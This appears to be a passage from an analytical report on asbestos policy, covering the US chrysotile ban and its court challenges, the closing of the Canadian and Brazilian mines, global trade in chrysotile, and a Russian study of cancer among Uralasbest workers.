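| May 26, 2036 | OxyChem's third membrane conversion |

OxyChem got more time because converting plants to membranes is more complicated and the company has to convert them one at a time. In return, EPA requires any company that uses chrysotile after 2029 to name the plants and their managers.

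The rule also covers brakes and gaskets, but chemical plants may keep chrysotile gaskets they have already installed. EPA reasoned that workers are at risk when they remove a gasket, not while it stays in place.

### EPA and the courts in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, under the Trump administration, EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to delay the lawsuits over the ban for the roughly 30 months it expected to spend reconsidering the rule. It wanted to review whether banning the diaphragms went further than the law required, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers*. In July it dropped the review and resumed defending the ban.

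Some of the challengers wanted a weaker rule and others a stronger one. Chemical industry associations asked the court to cancel the parts that affected chlorine and chemical plants. The United Steelworkers wanted protection for more of the workers who handle gaskets. Health groups, including the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO), wanted EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos. ADAO (2026) reported that at the hearing in June 2026, the government's lawyer argued that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical.

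The outlook for the rule worsened on September 15, when the same court struck down EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). But on November 19, 2026, the court dismissed every challenge to the chrysotile ban because none of the challengers had proved standing, which required showing that the rule harmed them or their members. The industry associations had written almost nothing about standing in their opening brief, and the court said they had left the judges guessing who their members were and how the ban would injure them (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

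The ban therefore stands, partly by luck, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. Olin, which makes chlorine with chrysotile, could probably have shown that the ban harmed it, but it had withdrawn from the case in May to concentrate on asking EPA for more time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. If Olin had stayed in the case, the court might have had to rule on the ban itself, and the methylene chloride decision suggests that EPA could have lost.

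### Olin's request for two more years

Olin's *Petition Under Section 6(g) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) asks EPA to move the company's deadline from May 2029 to May 2031. Olin owns about 35 percent of American capacity for making chlorine and caustic soda, and its plants that use chrysotile diaphragms account for about 14 percent of the national total. The company says it has only one facility for building replacement cells, and that switching to membranes would cost more than $3 billion. If it had to meet the 2029 deadline, it would close a plant in Freeport, Texas, and chlorine for water treatment and bleach would become scarcer. Imports could not easily make up for a shortage of bleach, because bleach degrades in transit.

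Olin's best argument for an extension is that it is developing a diaphragm that contains neither asbestos nor PFAS, which it expects to demonstrate at full scale by the end of 2027. Without an extension, it would install diaphragms containing PFAS, which would stay in place for 15 to 20 years. A deadline that is too short can therefore commit a plant to a poor substitute for longer than the extension would have lasted.

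The rest of the petition is less convincing. It estimates the lost output at 460,000 tons a year if EPA refuses and calls this half of Olin's diaphragm capacity, but it gives the same 460,000 tons as a quarter of capacity if EPA agrees. It also argues that two more years would not increase workers' exposure, because Olin has stopped making chrysotile diaphragms and will have to remove the old ones anyway. Yet it lists treatments that extend the life of old cells among the tasks that can expose workers, and these would continue until the conversion ended. Olin (2023) had already proposed the same timetable, a seven-year phase-out, and EPA rejected it for lack of evidence that the company needed that long.

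### Why chlorine plants are easier to convert than aircraft

Only three companies, with eight plants, had to convert, so EPA could set a date for each conversion and will know exactly who has missed it. The companies can also afford their own research. A substitute already existed, and by the figures Olin cites, about two thirds of American diaphragm capacity already ran without asbestos. But the companies had no deadline before 2024. Olin has applied to patent its new diaphragm since EPA issued the ban, which suggests that the deadline encouraged the search for a better substitute, although a company asking for an extension has a strong incentive to publicize its progress.

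The companies also have bargaining power because they are few and large. An official who refuses Olin's request has to consider the effect on drinking water in cities that buy its chlorine, while no single aircraft owner could threaten a comparable disruption.

In aviation, the cost of switching falls on tens of thousands of owners, and the reward for inventing a new fuel is small because the American market for aviation gasoline is about 0.1% the size of the market for car gasoline. Owners also keep light aircraft for decades, so the turnover that removed most leaded cars from the road is slow in aviation. NASCAR could switch much more easily because one organization chose the fuel for every car in its races.

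The exemption for aircraft has made a replacement harder to sell because pilots could keep buying a fuel that worked. A developer had to persuade them to pay for paperwork and perhaps new parts with no gain in performance. The first certificate covering all airplane engines came in 2022, 26 years after the ban on leaded road fuel. Federal rules now protect 100LL directly by requiring airports that accept federal grants to keep offering it until safe unleaded fuels are widely available, as the FAA (2026) emphasized when it released its plan. In the 1970s, by contrast, EPA ordered filling stations to stock unleaded gasoline for cars. The caution about aircraft is reasonable, since a pilot who cannot find the right fuel may take off with the wrong one, but it forces new fuels to compete with 100LL at most airports until about 2030.

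The supply of lead could still run out first. The American market depends on a single maker of TEL, Innospec, which has indicated that it will eventually stop making it. The FAA expects the country would then have to buy from suppliers in places such as China.

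## Canada and Brazil, two asbestos exporters that passed bans

The chrysotile in American chlorine plants came mainly from Brazil, even though Brazil's Supreme Court had declared its extraction and use unconstitutional in 2017. The country's only asbestos mine was still operating at the time, and the court did not strike down the state law that let the mine keep exporting until September 2026. Canada, once a far larger exporter, banned asbestos in 2018, seven years after its last mines stopped operating.

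### Quebec's mining towns

Most of Canada's chrysotile came from two towns in southeastern Quebec, Thetford Mines and Asbestos, where mining began in the late 1870s. The Jeffrey mine in Asbestos grew into a pit about two kilometers wide, and the company moved streets to make room for it. In the early 1970s Canada produced more than 1.5 million tons a year. Then its customers in North America and Europe began to restrict asbestos, and by 2010 output had fallen to about 100,000 tons. Canada exported nearly all of it, mostly to India and other Asian countries.

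Public money supported the industry as it shrank. Quebec took over one of the largest producers, Asbestos Corporation, in the early 1980s. In 1984 the federal and provincial governments and the mining companies founded the Asbestos Institute, later renamed the Chrysotile Institute, to promote controlled use. The federal government gave the institute about C$250,000 a year in its last years. Renner reported in 2007 that the institute's president, Clément Godbout, blamed asbestos cancers on the amphibole types and on careless past practices, such as blowing asbestos onto walls. He considered chrysotile a cost-effective ingredient for cement water pipes in poor countries.

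While Quebec shipped chrysotile to Asia, contractors were removing old asbestos from the Parliament buildings in Ottawa. The two policies did not flatly contradict each other, because loose asbestos insulation releases fibers more easily than asbestos cement does. But a Canadian mining company could not control how a builder in India cut a roofing sheet. Nebehay reported for Reuters in 2011 that critics of the exports made this point about countries without workplace safeguards.

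Prime Minister Stephen Harper nevertheless defended the exports when he campaigned in Quebec that spring. By then the mines employed only several hundred people, but those people lived in a few constituencies, and one of Harper's ministers, Christian Paradis, represented Thetford Mines. In June 2011 Canada again helped block the listing of chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention.

### The reversal of 2011 and 2012

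By the end of November 2011, neither town was producing chrysotile, for the first time in about 130 years. Most of the ore that could be reached from the Jeffrey mine's pit was gone. The mine's backers needed public money to dig underground, and on June 29, 2012, Quebec's Liberal government promised them a C$58 million loan.

The Liberals lost the provincial election on September 4. The winner, the Parti Québécois, had promised to cancel the loan and use the money to bring other employers to the region. On September 14, before the new premier, Pauline Marois, took office, Paradis announced that Canada would stop opposing the treaty listing. He also offered up to C$50 million to help the mining region find other work. The new provincial government cancelled the loan, and neither mine reopened.

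There is good evidence that the business collapsed before the policy changed. Output had fallen by more than 90% while both governments were still defending the industry, and the federal government stopped defending it only when no mine was running. Paradis's explanation supports this reading. He argued that it made no sense for Canada to oppose the listing when the only province that mined chrysotile was about to prohibit mining it. He blamed Marois for the loss to the region and did not concede that chrysotile was too dangerous to sell. The medical evidence had also changed little since 2006, when Canada was already objecting to the listing.

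The loan supports the opposite reading. The world still used about 2 million tons of asbestos a year in 2011, so a reopened Jeffrey mine would have had customers, and its backers expected it to run for decades. Doctors, unions and victims' groups had campaigned against the exports for years, and by 2012 a party that hoped to govern Quebec was willing to promise to end them. The election decided what happened to the mine, though voters had other reasons to remove the Liberals, including a long student strike and allegations of corruption.

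The mines probably stopped in 2011 because they had lost markets and depleted their ore, and they stayed shut because of the election. The federal government then had little to lose by reversing its position. Its support ended only when there were no working mines and no prospect of a new one, not when the industry became small, as is often said. The industry had been small for years before 2012, and Harper had still campaigned for it.

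### Canada's ban of 2018

The Canadian ban took effect on December 30, 2018. It prohibited the import, sale and use of asbestos and of most products containing it, and a related rule prohibited most exports. Canada had no asbestos miners left to lose their jobs, so the ban mainly affected companies that imported goods such as brake pads and cement pipe.

Even this late ban had exceptions. Chlorine producers may use asbestos diaphragms until the end of 2029, the same year most American plants must stop. Companies may also recover magnesium from the huge heaps of asbestos-containing waste around the old mines.

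Canada had changed its diplomatic position well before the ban. It was not among the seven countries that blocked the treaty listing in May 2017, according to Hazards' *Surviving asbestos* (2017). In 2020 the residents of Asbestos voted to rename their town Val-des-Sources.

### The Supreme Court's rulings in Brazil

Brazil banned the amphibole types of asbestos in 1991. A 1995 federal law allowed companies to mine, sell and use chrysotile under "controlled and safe" conditions, much as the Canadian institute recommended. São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and other states later passed their own bans. The National Confederation of Industrial Workers challenged these bans in the Supreme Court and argued publicly that they would destroy jobs, according to a legal history, *Workers’ rights in the context of the ‘UNsafe and Uncontrolled’ use*.

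In a direct challenge to the 1995 law, five of the nine justices who voted found it unconstitutional, one short of the six needed for a binding decision. The court instead invalidated the law through two other cases. On August 24, 2017, it upheld São Paulo's ban and held, as a step in its reasoning, that the federal permission for chrysotile was unconstitutional. On November 29, it upheld Rio de Janeiro's ban and made that finding binding on all courts and public authorities. Brazil is the only country where the courts, rather than the legislature or government, imposed an asbestos ban.

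Brazil was still actively mining asbestos when the court ruled. Its only working asbestos mine was Cana Brava, in Minaçu, in northern Goiás state. The mine belongs to Sama, a subsidiary of the building materials company Eternit. The ruling did not take effect for everyone until February 2019, when the court published the full judgment. Sama suspended work that year, according to *Decreto libera extração de amianto em Goiás*, a report in the Goiás newspaper O Popular.

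### The Goiás export law

The suspension did not last. On July 16, 2019, Goiás passed Law 20.514, which allowed companies in the state to mine and process chrysotile only for export. The law was to remain valid for as long as there was ore to extract, according to the text reproduced in Nunes Marques (2025), *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.200 Goiás*, the written vote of a Supreme Court justice. A national association of labor prosecutors challenged the law within days.

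Eternit restarted in two steps. It first announced "temporary" processing of ore it had already dug, which would yield about 24,000 tons of fiber for export, and said it was not resuming mining (Crusoé, *Mesmo com proibição do STF, indústria anuncia exploração de amianto*). Processing began in February 2020. On November 17 of that year, the company announced that it would dig new ore, according to a civil action against Sama published by ABREA (2021), the Brazilian association of people exposed to asbestos.

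A federal judge responsible for the Minaçu area later ordered Sama to stop mining and exporting. An injunction kept the mine open until November 2022, when a higher court overturned the injunction and ordered Sama to stop immediately, according to O Popular's *Julgamento do STJ ordena que Sama pare de extrair amianto em Minaçu*. Two months later Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice handling the challenge to the Goiás law, suspended the civil case and let the mine keep operating. He reasoned that a lower court could not in effect strike down the state law while the Supreme Court was considering it.

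In early 2023, the full Supreme Court rejected the last appeals against its 2017 ruling while the mine was operating with permission from one of the court's justices. Rosa Weber, the court's president, said the justices had already debated chrysotile exhaustively, according to O Popular's *STF mantém proibição do uso de amianto crisotila*.

The challenge to the Goiás law took more than seven years. Most of the sessions were virtual, with justices submitting written votes over several days, and any of them could halt the proceedings by asking for more time or for a hearing in open court. Kazan-Allen (2026), in *Here We Go Again?*, a commentary written two weeks before the final ruling, lists the interruptions. The main events were these:

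| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Labor prosecutors challenge the export law |
| April 2020 | The court removes the case from its virtual agenda |
| February 2023 | Virtual hearings begin, and Weber halts them |
| June 2023 | Moraes votes to strike down the law after a delay of 12 months; Weber votes for no delay; Gilmar Mendes asks for more time |
| August 2024 | Goiás passes a second law, which gives the mine up to five years to close |
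| October 2024 | Mendes votes for a delay of five years and Edson Fachin for none; Moraes halts the session |
| March 2025 | Moraes changes his proposed delay to 24 months; Nunes Marques asks for more time |
| October 2025 | Nunes Marques votes for five years; André Mendonça asks for more time |
| April 2026 | Luiz Fux asks for more time |
| September 18, 2026 | The court strikes down the law unanimously and without a delay |

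Moraes, Weber, Mendes, Fachin and Nunes Marques all thought the export law was unconstitutional. They disagreed only about how much time to give the mine to close. The mine kept running for more than three years after the first votes, longer than either of the delays Moraes proposed. If the court had adopted Moraes's first suggestion in June 2023, Sama would have had to stop around the middle of 2024. If it had struck down the law as soon as the prosecutors sued and granted the full five years Mendes wanted, the mine would also have closed in 2024. The mine exported almost 167,000 tons that year.

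The second Goiás law helped prolong the dispute. The state government submitted the bill and the legislature approved it on the same day, according to the news site STG News. Mendes and Nunes Marques then cited the law as a reason to grant five years, because they thought the state was better able than the court to plan the closure. STG News also reports that the governor, Ronaldo Caiado, met Moraes on October 22, 2024, the day Moraes halted the session. Moraes later doubled the delay he was proposing, though he continued to vote against the law. The timing alone does not prove that the governor persuaded him.

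The delay failed because it did not get the required eight votes, two thirds of the full court, according to *STF anula lei de Goiás que autorizava extração de amianto crisotila* (Levi, 2026). The decision also left little support for the second law's timetable, which would have run until 2029. *STF decide pelo fim do amianto no Brasil* (Malheiros, 2026) described the ruling as the end of asbestos production in the country. That is the natural reading, though Sama had already resumed operations once after a binding decision.

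### What the mine was worth

The argument for delay was that the town of Minaçu depended on the mine. Sama had built the town, and residents called the company the town's mother. A monument at the entrance to the town welcomes visitors to the "asbestos capital". Nunes Marques cites a study by the geographers Gonçalves and Dumont, which found that the mine had become the main source of jobs and municipal revenue and that the town had not diversified over several decades. The federal government's lawyers warned the court that the town's "social subsistence" was at stake.

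The asbestos mine provided few jobs by then, about 300 according to ABREA and about 350 according to Kazan-Allen. Minaçu had also gained a second employer, Serra Verde, which began commercial production there in 2024 of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. It now provides about as many jobs as the asbestos mine. Kazan-Allen, a long-standing campaigner against asbestos, thought the new mine made a ruling against the old one more likely. This is plausible, since the new jobs weakened the best argument for a long delay, but the judges whose votes were published from 2023 to 2025 had already agreed that the law should be struck down.

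Giving a town time to adjust is reasonable in principle, but people in Minaçu had known since 2017 that asbestos mining was unconstitutional. The rare earth mine exists because there was a valuable deposit nearby, which few mining towns can count on. Quebec's asbestos region received public money for new employers as it lost its mines, which is a more dependable way to help than letting a mine keep operating.

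Kazan-Allen puts the mine's output for 2026 at about 172,000 tons, worth about $90 million in exports, or a little over $500 a ton. Her figure comes from the US Geological Survey's 2026 summary, which covers production only up to 2025, and it is probably too high for 2026. Eternit sold 22,000 tons of chrysotile in the first quarter, a pace of 88,000 tons a year and 26.9 percent less than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Eternit (ETER3) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The company attributed the fall in chrysotile revenue to maintenance, changes in the market and the exchange rate.

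Chrysotile still mattered to Eternit's profits. Quartr's *Eternit (ETER3) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that net income fell by 55.4 percent in the second quarter, partly because of a sharp drop in the chrysotile business, even though total revenue grew. Owners can therefore have reason to defend an export industry even when it employs few people and makes up a modest part of their sales.

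Goiás defended the mine for seven years over a few hundred jobs. Elected politicians in both Canada and Brazil were willing to support an industry this small. Those in Canada stopped when the mines were already idle and an election had ended the last plan to reopen one. The Goiás government never stopped, and prosecutors and judges, who do not depend on votes in Minaçu, had to overrule it.

### Exporting what a country has banned at home

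After 2019, Brazilians could not legally buy chrysotile roofing, but Sama could export the fiber for roofing elsewhere. Most of it went to Asia, especially India. Pooja Gupta, who coordinates a campaign for an asbestos ban in India, told the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato that the exports were "inhumane" because Eternit knew what the mineral did to people.

Britain had done much the same with TEL, which Innospec kept making for foreign markets for 20 years after British filling stations stopped selling leaded gasoline. The politics are similar in both cases, because a ban on domestic use protects voters, while a ban on exports eliminates local jobs and mostly protects foreigners. A government may even find exports easier to defend once domestic use has ended, because it can tell its citizens that they are safe.

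This was only partly true in Goiás. Workers still had to dig, process and transport the ore, and all three can release fibers. Nunes Marques cited this risk as one of his grounds for rejecting the law. He also argued that the constitution's protection of health follows from human dignity, which does not depend on nationality or residence. If other courts accepted this argument, a country that found a product too dangerous for its own people would struggle to justify exporting it. He nevertheless voted to let the exports continue for another five years.

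Eternit's own business makes it hard to believe the usual defense of such exports, that poorer countries need the product because they cannot afford the alternatives. The company still makes fiber cement in Brazil, now without asbestos, and sold 176,000 tons of it in the first quarter of 2026, eight times its chrysotile volume. Nunes Marques also noted that affordable substitutes had been available for some time. Substitutes may cost more than chrysotile in India, but Brazil, a middle-income country with a large market for cheap roofing, has managed the change.

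Cana Brava's exports in 2024 equaled about 18 percent of the asbestos used worldwide in 2025. Closing the mine would reduce consumption by that much only if Brazil's customers switched to other materials, and they could instead buy more chrysotile from Russia or Kazakhstan.

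## Who still mines and buys chrysotile

Four countries mine nearly all of the world's chrysotile, and thirteen countries in Asia and the former Soviet Union use nearly all of it. USGS's *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends 1900 through 2003* puts consumption in 2003 at 2.11 million tons, about 45 percent of the 1980 level, which implies that the world used about 4.7 million tons in 1980. It now uses roughly a quarter of that. But the decline had largely stopped by 2015, and USGS (2025) estimates that consumption stayed between 1.1 million and 1.4 million tons a year for the next decade.

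### Output by country

Flanagan gives these figures for mine production, in metric tons:

| Country | 2024 | 2025 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 306,900 | 310,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 225,700 | 250,000 |
| China | 250,000 (estimated) | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 166,890 | 150,000 |
| Zimbabwe | Unknown | Unknown |
| World, rounded | 949,000 | 960,000 |

The Russian figures are probably much too low. A year earlier, the same series had put Russian output at 600,000 tons in both 2023 and 2024. Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia’s Asbestos Curtain*, asked an unnamed "informed source" about the apparent collapse. The source called the low world total "a bit of a mirage" and said that newer data showed Russia producing at typical levels. The source probably helps to compile the statistics, having referred to data "we've since received". The correction is hard to check because USGS has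 paused publication of its detailed yearbook tables.

If Russia still mines about 600,000 tons a year, world output is about 1.25 million tons. Flanagan's estimate of 2025 world consumption, 930,000 tons, would then be too low by roughly 300,000 tons, and Brazil's 2024 exports would be about 13 percent of world output, not 18 percent.

Zimbabwe is at most a small producer. According to USGS (2022), a company began recovering fiber from old waste at the King Mine in Mashava in 2019. The company pumped the water out of the shafts and started selling real estate to pay for reopening the mine, which it expected to produce up to 75,000 tons a year. USGS has had no news of the project since.

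The mines will not run out of ore soon, unlike the Jeffrey mine in Quebec, which nearly did. Russia alone reports reserves of 110 million tons, enough to mine 600,000 tons a year for more than 180 years.

### Consumption by country

Barry Castleman, an American asbestos researcher, calculated national consumption for 2023, and Kazan-Allen (2025), in *Global Asbestos Snapshot August 2025*, published his results. This table sets some of them beside the USGS estimates for 2003, in metric tons:

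| Country | 2003 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 192,000 | 482,000 |
| China | 492,000 | 284,000 |
| Uzbekistan | 42,400 | 125,000 |
| Russia | 429,000 | 109,000 |
| Thailand | 133,000 | 37,600 |
| Kazakhstan | 174,000 | 15,000 |
| Ukraine | 156,000 | Since banned |
| Brazil | 78,400 | Since banned |
| Iran | 75,800 | Since banned |

Most countries that were large users in 2003 have since cut back sharply or stopped. India has increased its use and now accounts for more than a third of world consumption. Its 2023 consumption may have been unusually high, since its imports averaged less than 400,000 tons a year between 2020 and 2025. Indonesia was the fifth largest user in 2023, with 94,400 tons. Use per person is highest in Central Asia. Uzbekistan used 3.4 kilograms per person, about eleven times as much as India.

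Sanctions on Russia have made the trade harder to follow. In 2022 India recorded imports of 42,525 tons of asbestos from Georgia and 49,923 tons from Turkey, though neither country mines it. IBAS's *Global Asbestos Trade 2023* (2023) suggests that these shipments may have started in Russia. Turkey bans asbestos, so if the records are right, its ban did not stop the fiber from passing through the country.

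### What the count of bans includes

IBAS's *Current Asbestos Bans* (2026), revised in June, has 74 entries: 70 of the 193 members of the United Nations, Taiwan, and three territories (Gibraltar, Greenland and New Caledonia). IBAS campaigns for bans, but *International Collaboration and Leadership*, published by the Australian government agency ASSEA, calls the IBAS list the most comprehensive there is.

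To qualify for the list, a country must have banned every type of asbestos in general uses such as construction, insulation and textiles, though it may exempt minor uses, usually special seals and gaskets. The United States is on the list although some of its chlorine plants may use chrysotile until 2036, and Brazil was on it while the Cana Brava mine was exporting. The list also doesn't measure enforcement. In 2012 IBAS heard that shops in the Seychelles were still getting asbestos products from abroad. Countries can also cancel their bans, as Mongolia did in June 2011, eleven months after issuing its ban.

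None of the thirteen countries in Castleman's calculation is on the list. Together they used about 1.28 million tons in 2023, roughly as much as the world mined that year. Another dozen bans in countries that no longer buy chrysotile would hardly change the trade, but a ban in India alone could cut it by a third.

### Mining towns and their governments

Uralasbest, Russia's second largest producer, runs the world's largest active chrysotile pit at Asbest, a town in the Urals named after the mineral. IBAS's *Behind the Asbestos Curtain* (2021) reports that the town celebrates Chrysotile Protection Day on April 16. An older article on the campaign site Mines and Communities reported that 17 percent of residents worked for the company, that the whole Russian industry employed 38,500 people, and that some 400,000 depended on the mines and factories. An industry has reason to quote a high estimate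 of its dependents, but the 38,500 employees alone are about a hundred times the workforce at Minaçu, which the government of Goiás defended for seven years.

The national economy has much less at stake. Russia used 109,000 tons at home in 2023, so it had about 490,000 tons to export. At the $480 to $500 a ton that importers reported paying, that is worth about $240 million a year, well under a tenth of one percent of Russia's export earnings. The companies don't seem to be thriving either. Orenburg Minerals, the largest producer, lost almost a billion rubles in 2022. In March 2025 Uralasbest announced a three-day week, which workers already on the minimum wage expected to cut their income by up to 30 percent, and dropped the plan within days because they objected. It paid no dividend for 2024, according to Kazan-Allen (2025), in *Ongoing Crisis in Russian Asbestos Monotown?*

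A weak company in a one-company town can be harder to close than a profitable company, because nobody has the money to replace the jobs. The Russian government spent around half a billion dollars on 49 such towns in 2010 and 2011. In Asbest, the aid paved part of the road to Yekaterinburg, but the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, reported that it created few jobs outside the mine.

Kazakhstan's only producer, Kostanai Minerals, depends even more on foreign buyers, because the country uses only about 6 percent of what it mines. The company's chief executive reported in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Our goal is to become a champion in the chrysotile industry* (2016) that the government had extended its mining contract by 25 years. Two years later, the company's technical director, Aibol Smagulov, credited the industry's revival to government support, including Kazakhstan's promotion of chrysotile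 abroad. It is less clear who profits, because the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, found the owners of Kostanai Minerals and Orenburg Minerals hard to identify.

Producers are also looking for new uses in Russia because consumption there fell by 83 percent between 1995 and 2023. In July 2026 the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that engineers at Perm's polytechnic university had proposed adding chrysotile to asphalt. In their tests, adding 1.2 to 1.8 percent fiber increased the asphalt's compressive strength at 50°C by 30 to 40 percent. The fiber also holds bitumen so well that road builders could leave out the mineral powder they now buy. A million tons of asphalt with 1.5 percent fiber would use 15,000 tons of chrysotile, and the crews who later milled up the roads would have to handle it.

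### Cheap roofing

Buyers in India and Indonesia, who have no mining towns to protect, use chrysotile mainly because it makes a cheap roof that does not rust. Customers can compare prices at the shop but not the risk of a cancer that may develop thirty years later, so a manufacturer who pays more for imported substitute fibers has trouble recovering the cost.

The saving from using chrysotile is small. Chrysotile makes up roughly a tenth of an asbestos-cement sheet by weight, so a 20-kilogram sheet contains about 2 kilograms, which costs the manufacturer about a dollar at recent import prices. If substitute fibers cost three times as much per sheet, each sheet would cost about $2 more to make. A roof of 20 sheets would cost about $40 more, which matters to a poor household. Under the same assumption, the added cost for all of India would be about $470 million a year, or 33 cents a person,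 which a government could afford to subsidize. These figures exclude the cost of converting factories and the cost to owners of removing old roofs.

### How the industry defends its market

The International Chrysotile Association, a trade group for producers and manufacturers, promotes controlled use worldwide. Scientists with ties to the industry have made much of the case for it. According to Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety, asbestos trade groups financed David Bernstein, a toxicologist who traveled widely to argue that chrysotile leaves the lungs quickly. Bernstein relied on experiments in which animals breathed the fibers for five days. David Egilman, a Brown University professor who had testified for people suing asbestos companies, objected that the standard test for cancer lasts two years. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested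 interests* (Baur and Frank, 2021) describes such work as part of a long tradition in the industry.

Both sides have conflicts of interest, and Egilman's objection is scientifically stronger. A fiber that leaves the lungs faster should do less harm per breath, but a worker who inhales more fibers every day never clears them all.

Indonesia's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that asbestos products must carry hazard warnings, after consumer advocates challenged the labeling rules. An association of fiber-cement manufacturers then sued the advocates for damages. Even if such a suit fails, defending against it takes time and money that a small group can spare less easily than a trade association, and the risk of being sued may deter other groups from seeking warning labels.

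### The case for controlled use

Smagulov made the producers' case in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *We are diversifying our production* (2018). He said that chrysotile fibers dissolve in the body within two weeks, and that nobody had found any harm from chrysotile in Kazakhstan or any other country that produces and uses it. The second claim was already wrong, because studies of miners in Quebec and China had linked chrysotile to lung cancer.

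A more careful case for chrysotile is that, although it can cause cancer, the danger depends on the dose, and employers can keep the dose low. Uralasbest does not call asbestos dust safe, but points to its dust controls and protective clothing. Jargin (2023), in *Asbestos-related Cancer*, adds that most risk estimates come from workers who breathed far more fiber than workers do today. Researchers estimate the risk at lower doses by extending a straight line from those high doses down to zero, and nobody has proved that the relationship is linear. Once the fiber is set in cement, little of it escapes unless someone cuts or breaks the sheet. If all this is right, a poor country that bans chrysotile gives up cheap roofs to avoid a risk it could manage.

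WHO and its cancer agency, IARC, reject this conclusion. In the *WHO IARC Statement* (2013), they say that the most efficient way to eliminate asbestos diseases is to stop using every type of asbestos. Even if a well-run factory can keep exposure low, their position holds as long as there is reason to doubt that this is achievable everywhere the product goes.

### The study of Asbest's miners and millers

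The best test of how well a producer can control the risk comes from Asbest. IARC and a Moscow institute of occupational health studied 30,445 people, a third of them women, who had worked for Uralasbest for at least a year between 1975 and 2010, and tracked deaths among them from 1976 through 2015. They used more than 90,000 measurements of airborne dust, going back to 1951, to estimate how much each worker had breathed over a career.

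Schüz, Kovalevskiy and colleagues (2024) reported in the main results that 11,110 of the workers had died by the end of the study. Among men, deaths from lung cancer rose with exposure to dust, and the most exposed group had a risk about 40 percent higher than the least exposed. The pattern was less clear among women. Thirteen workers had died of mesothelioma, and the risk was about 7.6 times higher in workers with at least 80 fiber-years of exposure, the equivalent of breathing air with two fibers per cubic centimeter for 40 years. With so few deaths, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to almost 50. The researchers found no link with cancers of the larynx or ovary.

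Olsson, Schüz and colleagues (2025), in *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, then used death rates in the surrounding region to estimate how many deaths to expect among the workers. Among men, they counted 556 deaths from lung cancer, about 90 (20 percent) more than expected. The excess was 30 percent in the group that had breathed the most dust. Among women, the excess was 35 percent, but there were only 41 deaths, so it could be due to chance.

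These comparisons probably understate the harm, because Uralasbest hired healthy people and gave them regular checkups. Its male workers had a 14 percent lower death rate than other men in the region. When Olsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the excess of lung cancer in men rose from 20 to 39 percent.

The results give some support to defenders of controlled use. Men with the least dust exposure had about the same lung cancer rate as other men in the region. Among men hired before 1975, those who worked in the dusty factories for more than five years had more lung cancer than those who worked in the open pit, but among men hired later there was no significant difference. Olsson and colleagues think better dust control in the factories probably explains the change. A worker exposed at the current American limit of 0.1 fibers per cubic centimeter would accumulate 4 fiber-years in 40 years,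 far below the levels at which the study detected mesothelioma.

But the evidence for dust control is weak. Only 14 of the factory workers hired after 1974 had died of lung cancer by 2015, and many of the rest were still too young for a disease that usually appears decades after exposure. The miners breathed asbestos too, so a rate similar to theirs could still be above normal. Thirteen deaths from mesothelioma are too few to show that any dose is safe.

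Other chrysotile mines have had very different results. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* (Wang, Yano and colleagues, 2013) reports 4.7 times the expected number of lung cancer deaths among 1,539 miners. At Balangero in Italy the excess was 14 percent, which is within the range of chance. Some of the difference may come from the comparison populations. Two thirds of the men surveyed at Uralasbest in 2017 smoked, and where smoking already causes a lot of lung cancer, the same number of extra deaths is a smaller percentage increase.

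### The dispute over Russian data and money

Russia's health ministry, which opposes a ban on chrysotile, paid for the study. The Canadian campaign group RightOnCanada argued in *IARC fails to address ethical and scientific improprieties* that the ministry's purpose was to support the claim that chrysotile can be used safely. The lead Russian scientist, Evgeny Kovalevskiy, disclosed that companies had paid him to assess asbestos exposure at their workplaces. He had joined Russian delegations to treaty meetings and attended events held by the International Chrysotile Association. In 2012 he testified on the industry's side in Brazil's Supreme Court.

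In *Cancer Crisis Looms as Asbestos Use Continues*, Kazan-Allen (2024) also criticized the data. The researchers lost track of 12 percent of the workers, and she thought 13 deaths from mesothelioma and 7 from asbestosis were suspiciously few compared with deaths at the mines in Quebec and Italy.

IARC answered that the industry had no part in collecting the causes of death. According to its Q&A about the study, *Cancer mortality in chrysotile miners and millers, Russian Federation* (2024), IARC staff coded the original death certificates and combined them with the exposure data only when both were ready for analysis. But both sets of records reached IARC through the Moscow institute where Kovalevskiy worked, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because Russian law keeps the raw data private.

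IARC's precautions make it unlikely that anyone invented or removed deaths on a large scale. But doctors often miss mesothelioma, and careful coding in France cannot recover a diagnosis that a doctor in the Urals never made. The likely errors therefore make chrysotile look safer than it is. Even so, a study that Russia's government paid for, with an industry-linked scientist among its leaders, found that Russian chrysotile causes cancer. That finding is more reliable than the study's estimate of how much cancer chrysotile causes, which is best read as a minimum.

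### Where the fiber goes after the mine

Critics of Canada's exports objected that a mining company cannot control what builders abroad do with the fiber, and even a perfect result at Asbest would not answer that objection. Uralasbest has a laboratory, decades of dust records and a company clinic, but roofers have none of these. If all the chrysotile India consumed in 2023 went into roofing, it would be enough for about 240 million 20-kilogram sheets. Builders cut and drill sheets like these in villages and city lanes where no inspector measures the air, and every sheet will eventually have to be taken down.

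Conditions in some factories are also poor. Kazan-Allen cites an August 2025 article that described workers at a roofing maker in Turkmenistan crushing raw asbestos and mixing it with cement. The article did not mention any protection. Researchers who tested air and lung tissue in Kyrgyzstan found a "remarkable amount" of chrysotile in both. They also found amphibole fibers in the lungs, although nobody had mined, imported or used amphiboles there. This weakens Smagulov's argument, which depends on people in the region breathing only chrysotile.

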